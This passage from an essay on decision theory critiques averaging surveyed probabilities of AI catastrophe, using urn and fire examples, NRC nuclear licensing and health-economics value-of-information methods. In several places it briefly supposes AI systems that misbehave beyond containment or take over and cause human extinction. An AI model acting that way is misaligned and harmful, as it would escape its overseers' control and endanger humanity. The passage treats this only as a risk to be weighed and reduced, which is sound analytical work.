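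The size of the possible loss matters too. If a fire costs 2,000 instead of 100, a 1% risk justifies spending 10 on rewiring, so we should rewire every house and gain nothing by learning the name. Bates's low-risk worlds have risks of up to 3%, and the loss would be humanity's future. Many precautions would be worth taking in both kinds of world, as Bates's argument about cheap interventions implies. Finding out which world we live in is most valuable when we are considering expensive and disruptive measures, such as giving up much of the economic benefit of AGI.

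Bates also used "value of information" more loosely, to mean how well the answer to a survey question separates low-risk simulations from high-risk ones. This measures how much an answer would tell us about the risk, but we also need to know which actions the answer would change, what they cost, and how reliably research could provide it. Research could probably find an electrician's name in somebody's records, but nobody has a record of how hard it will be to contain an AGI, and learning that survey respondents disagree about it doesn't give us the answer.

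It is easier to look for events that would change our minds. One defender of AI risk forecasts imagined two people who would both be more worried if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first puts the existential risk at one in a million, thinks such an attack has a 1% chance, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second puts the risk at 10%, thinks the attack has an 80% chance, and would move only to 10.2%. The attack would be much more informative to the first person, but that person's estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000 to the risk, ten times their stated total. Anyone who plans to learn from warning signs should check that their current estimate already accounts for the chance of seeing them.

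### Work that helps in some worlds but not others

The benefit of an action is the average fall in risk over all possible worlds. If the fall is larger in some worlds than in others, the mean risk alone is not enough to calculate that average.

Suppose a given amount of safety work halves the odds of catastrophe. If the risk is 50%, the odds fall from 1 to 0.5 and the risk falls by 16.7 percentage points, to 33.3%. If the risk is 1%, it falls by only half a point, and if it is 99%, by about one point. So if we think 1% and 99% are equally likely, the mean risk is 50%, but the work lowers it by only about 0.7 points, because we are either nearly safe already or in an almost hopeless situation.

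This is a reason to think safety work may achieve less than the mean suggests. The FTX Foundation employee who proposed the coin games made this argument using an example of dangerous balls in urns, and pointed out that it assumes we can't affect which urn we get. The table uses the same three ways of arranging a 10% risk. The last two columns give the fall in total risk, in percentage points.

| Risks in the urns | Halve the odds of a dangerous ball in every urn | Halve the chance of picking a riskier urn |
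|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 10.1%, equally likely | 4.74 | 0.05 |
| 19% and 1%, equally likely | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 99.1% in one urn, 0.1% in nine others | 0.13 | 4.95 |

In the last row, improving each urn barely reduces the total risk, but improving our chances of avoiding the bad urn removes nearly half of it. Safety work can therefore look pointless or extremely valuable under the same distribution, depending on which part of the process we can change.

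The commenter applied this to the survey question about whether aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones. Suppose a quarter of the experts answer almost 0% and the rest almost 100%. They may disagree about a fact of nature that no work can change, or about who will be able to build AGI. If only a few rich organisations can build it, they can all afford alignment teams, but if anyone can, many builders won't have one. In the second case, policies that limit who can build AGI could move us from the dangerous world to the safe one. The survey doesn't distinguish between these cases.

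Bates's advice to study containment has the same gap. Whether humanity can contain a misbehaving AGI may depend partly on how good our security is when it arrives. If so, funding better security would change the answer researchers are trying to find, and might achieve more than the research. If the answer is instead a fixed fact about intelligent machines, research is more useful, because we could use it to decide whether to build AGI at all.

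### The same risk year after year

So far we have treated the catastrophe as a single event. But some dangers recur, and then uncertainty about the level of risk affects our chance of surviving every occurrence.

Suppose the annual risk is either 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal probability, and stays the same every year. The mean is 1%. Over 100 years, the chance of survival is 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 90.5% in the safer world and 0.981¹⁰⁰ = 14.7% in the more dangerous one, which averages to 52.6%. If we knew the annual risk was exactly 1%, the chance of survival would be 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 36.6%.

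Uncertainty helps because the risk we should assign to each year depends on whether civilisation has survived the years before it. The risk for the first year is 1%. A civilisation that has survived for 50 years is probably in the safer world, so its risk for the next year is 0.62%. After 100 years it is 0.35%. Applying the original 1% to every year ignores the evidence that survival provides.

The difference grows with time. The probability of surviving 1,000 years is about 18% with the uncertain risk and less than one in 20,000 with a known risk of 1% a year. The expected time until the catastrophe is 526 years with the uncertain risk and 100 years with the known one.

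The geometric mean of odds for the two yearly risks is 0.44%, which implies a 64.4% chance of surviving a century. That estimate is too optimistic, and the one based on the mean yearly risk is too pessimistic. The right method is to calculate the chance of survival in each world and then take the mean of those chances.

The spread also affects how much reducing the risk helps. Halving a known risk of 1% a year raises the chance of surviving a century by 24 percentage points, from 36.6% to 60.6%. Halving the uncertain risk raises it by 14 points, from 52.6% to 66.8%, because there is less danger to remove in the safer world.

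None of this lowers Bates's 9.65%, which is already the total probability of catastrophe, not a yearly rate. It does suggest that we could also learn which world we are in by waiting. But that is slow and dangerous, and we can't learn from the catastrophe itself, whereas a household that survives a fire can conclude that Smith probably did the wiring. Bates's strategy for low-risk worlds commits most of the resources after an outbreak, so it also depends on the first serious failure being survivable.

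### Geometric means of outcomes

There is a respectable argument for using the geometric mean when gambles repeat, but it applies to outcomes, not probabilities. Harwood's *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics* describes a gambler with $100 who bets on a fair coin. Heads increases the gambler's wealth by 50% and tails reduces it by 40%. The mean result of one flip is $105, so the bet looks good. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so someone who keeps playing will almost certainly end up with nearly nothing. After 100 flips, the mean is about $13,000 and the median is about 50 cents.

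Harwood argues that in situations like this we should consider choosing the option with the highest geometric average of whatever we care about, such as wealth or lives saved:

G = x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × …

The x's are the possible outcomes and the p's are their probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the formula gives p₁ ln x₁ + p₂ ln x₂ + …, which is linear in the probabilities. So when we are unsure of the probabilities in a single gamble of this kind, we still have to use their means. Someone who accepts Harwood's rule has no reason to use 1.6% in it instead of 9.65%.

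The rule would make a decision-maker much more cautious about AI. If catastrophe would leave a thousandth of humanity's future value, a 9.65% risk is as bad under this rule as a certain loss of 49% of that value, compared with 9.6% under the ordinary mean. If catastrophe would leave nothing, the geometric average is zero however small the risk is, so the rule would rate a 1% risk and a 50% risk as equally bad. Harwood also gives the case for the ordinary mean, including a theorem that anyone whose choices satisfy four conditions of rationality behaves as if maximising expected utility.

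### Disliking unknown odds

Many people prefer a known risk to an unknown one. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two cases in which this preference is inconsistent with assigning any single probability to each outcome.

In the first case, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. If they were acting on probabilities, they would have to think that red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the second urn.

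The second case uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black is more likely. Both times they choose the bet with known odds.

A common way to represent this attitude is the smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005. It works in two stages. We first calculate the expected utility of an action in each possible world. Then, instead of taking the plain mean of these values, we pass each one through a curve φ and average the results:

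value = weight₁ × φ(U₁) + weight₂ × φ(U₂) + …

A straight line for φ gives the ordinary mean. If φ bends so that bad worlds count for more, the decision-maker is ambiguity-averse.

For the house, a simple cautious version squares the expected loss in each world, takes the mean, and then takes the square root. The expected loss from doing nothing is 1 in the safe house and 50 in the Smith house, so the result is √(0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 50²) = 22.4. The owner would pay up to 22.4 for rewiring, more than twice the mean loss. The table compares other curves.

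| What we average | Equivalent certain loss | Attitude to not knowing the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Squares of the expected losses | 22.4 | Dislikes it |
| The expected losses themselves | 10.8 | Neutral |
| Square roots | 4.9 | Likes it |
| Logarithms | 2.2 | Likes it even more |

The last row corresponds to the geometric mean of probabilities, and the geometric mean of odds gives almost the same number, 2.5. So a person who acts on a geometric mean treats uncertainty about the risk as a reason for less concern. Ordinary caution would instead put the effective risk above the arithmetic mean. In Bates's simulation, 7.6% of the risks were above 35%, and about 5% were at least 50%, so the squared version would give an effective risk of at least 12.5%.

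There are good objections to ambiguity aversion. A landlord with 1,000 houses, each wired by a randomly chosen electrician, can expect about 108 fires, costing an average of 10.8 per house, and would waste money by paying 22.4 per house. The extra caution is easier to defend if one unknown electrician wired all 1,000, because the total cost would then be either about 1,000 or about 50,000. Humanity's position with AI is closer to the second case, since we can't spread the risk over many civilisations.

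It is also unclear which AI policies an ambiguity-averse person should prefer. Ambiguity aversion counts against whichever policy has the more uncertain result, and that may be delay. Bates mentioned the possibility that we delay AI out of caution and then die in a pandemic that it could have helped us cure, and the odds of that are unknown too.

### What regulators and health economists use

Nuclear engineers have dealt with wide, skewed distributions over risk for decades. When the owner of an American nuclear plant proposes a change that affects its licence, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may ask how the change would affect the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that damage the reactor core. Regulatory Guide 1.174 gives the limits.

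| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The NRC considers the change without requiring the plant's total frequency |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | The NRC considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | The NRC doesn't normally consider it |

The engineers put a distribution on each uncertain input, such as a pump's failure rate, and combine these distributions into one for the plant's risk, much as Bates did. The NRC then compares the mean of that distribution with the limits. The NRC (1997) guidelines already relied on mean estimates.

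The choice between the mean and the geometric mean can determine whether a plant passes. Suppose the core damage frequency has a geometric mean of 3 in 100,000 and a mean six times as high, the ratio in Bates's simulation. The mean is then 18 in 100,000, above the limit of 1 in 10,000 that applies to changes in the middle row. If the owner reported the geometric mean, the plant would appear to be well within the limit.

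The guide also requires engineers to avoid the mistake that shuffling may introduce into Bates's survey. If several parts share one uncertain failure rate, the simulation has to use the same draw for all of them. Suppose an accident happens only if two identical valves both fail, and each valve's failure probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. If the valves share the unknown rate, the mean chance that both fail is 0.018%. Drawing a separate rate for each valve gives only 0.010%, which understates the danger by almost half.

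Engineers compare the mean with the limit, but the NRC doesn't rely on the mean alone. It considers mean values adequate for parameter uncertainty, but not for uncertainty about the model or about what the model leaves out. For those, plant owners have to show that reasonable alternative assumptions wouldn't significantly change the result. The NRC also considers safety margins and backup systems, and expects owners to introduce a change more slowly when its effects are more uncertain.

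Health economics, Bates's own field, separates the uses of the mean and the distribution more sharply. Claxton (1999) argued in *The irrelevance of inference* that a health service should choose the treatment with the highest mean net benefit (the value of the extra health minus the extra cost), even if its advantage is not statistically significant. The distribution matters for deciding whether to pay for more research.

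Suppose a treatment costs $10,000 more than the current one and is equally likely to give patients either no extra healthy years or 1.2 of them. If a healthy year is worth $20,000, the net benefit is either −$10,000 or $14,000, with a mean of $2,000, so a health service should adopt the treatment. If the service could first learn whether the treatment works, it would adopt it only when it does, and the mean net benefit would be $7,000. Economists call the difference, $5,000 per patient, the expected value of perfect information. That value multiplied by the number of future patients is the most that any study could be worth, and *How to Ease the Pain* recommends comparing it with the cost of the research. *Value of information analysis in telehealth for chronic heart failure management* compares three ways of caring for patients, chooses the one with the highest expected net benefit, and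 then estimates the value of better evidence.

*Decision curve analysis* illustrates the same distinction with a statistician choosing between two bus routes. The statistician should take the bus that looks faster on the evidence so far, even if the difference isn't statistically significant, and might collect more data before the next trip. Waiting for significance before adopting a better medical prediction model could require studies of millions of people, and patients would do worse in the meantime.

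The mean in these calculations is the mean of the final result. The International Decision Support Initiative (iDSI) advises that when a model isn't linear, the best estimates of mean costs and outcomes come from varying the inputs in a simulation. Putting the average of each input into such a model can give the wrong answer, as it did for survival over a century.

This approach has influenced practice. The University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions* lists applications of the work of Claxton and colleagues. These include NICE's support for a unit to help with such decisions. NICE advises England's National Health Service on which treatments to fund. NICE can also approve a promising treatment temporarily while doctors collect more evidence.

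Bates's recommendation to spend more on research follows from this tradition, but the suggestion that a mean is a poor guide to action doesn't. Health economists would use the mean to decide what to do until the research is finished. However, they can usually reverse that decision when the results arrive. If a society deploys an AGI it can't control, later research won't help, so the first decision should account for the value of waiting for information.

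### How much risk is worth taking

Few economists have worked out what probability of catastrophe people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk a planner acting in the interest of all humanity would accept in return for faster economic growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid the risk. They compare futures in which AI can do all economically valuable work. In the best one, it shares our goals and makes everyone extremely rich, and in others it takes over and humanity dies out, immediately or later.

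Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety. If nobody can eliminate the risk, the planner may prefer not to develop AI that poses this risk at all. They think their estimate of the danger is conservative because it leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse.

The result depends on how much better wealth can make our lives. Take a much simpler version in which the future without AGI is worth 1, a future with safe AGI is worth 1 + g, and extinction is worth 0. Going ahead is worthwhile if (1 − p)(1 + g) > 1, so the gain, g, must be larger than the odds of catastrophe. With Bates's mean, the future would have to be at least 10.7% better to justify the risk, and with the geometric mean of odds, only 1.6% better. If extra wealth quickly stops making people much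 happier, the gain may be too small even if incomes rise enormously. Growiec and Prettner find that the planner accepts the risk only if there is no upper limit on how good life can become, and would still pay a lot to reduce it.

Bates's advice to find out which world we live in is also strongest here. Suppose safe AGI would make the future 5% better. The highest acceptable risk is then 4.8%, so a planner with a mean estimate of 9.65% should refuse to build it. But about half of the simulated worlds have a risk below 3%, and in those worlds going ahead would improve the future by at least 1.8%. If the survey's distribution fairly described our uncertainty, learning the true risk before deciding would be worth at least 0.9% of the value of humanity's future.

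A planner who uses 1.6% would build AGI immediately, because that figure is already below the limit. The planner would therefore also build it in the worlds where the risk is 50%.

Waiting may be harder in practice. Growiec and Prettner point out that competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI even if they would rather keep control, because rivals that hand them over can work faster and more cheaply. A single planner can pause to do the research, but a company or country that pauses alone may only let someone else take the gamble first.
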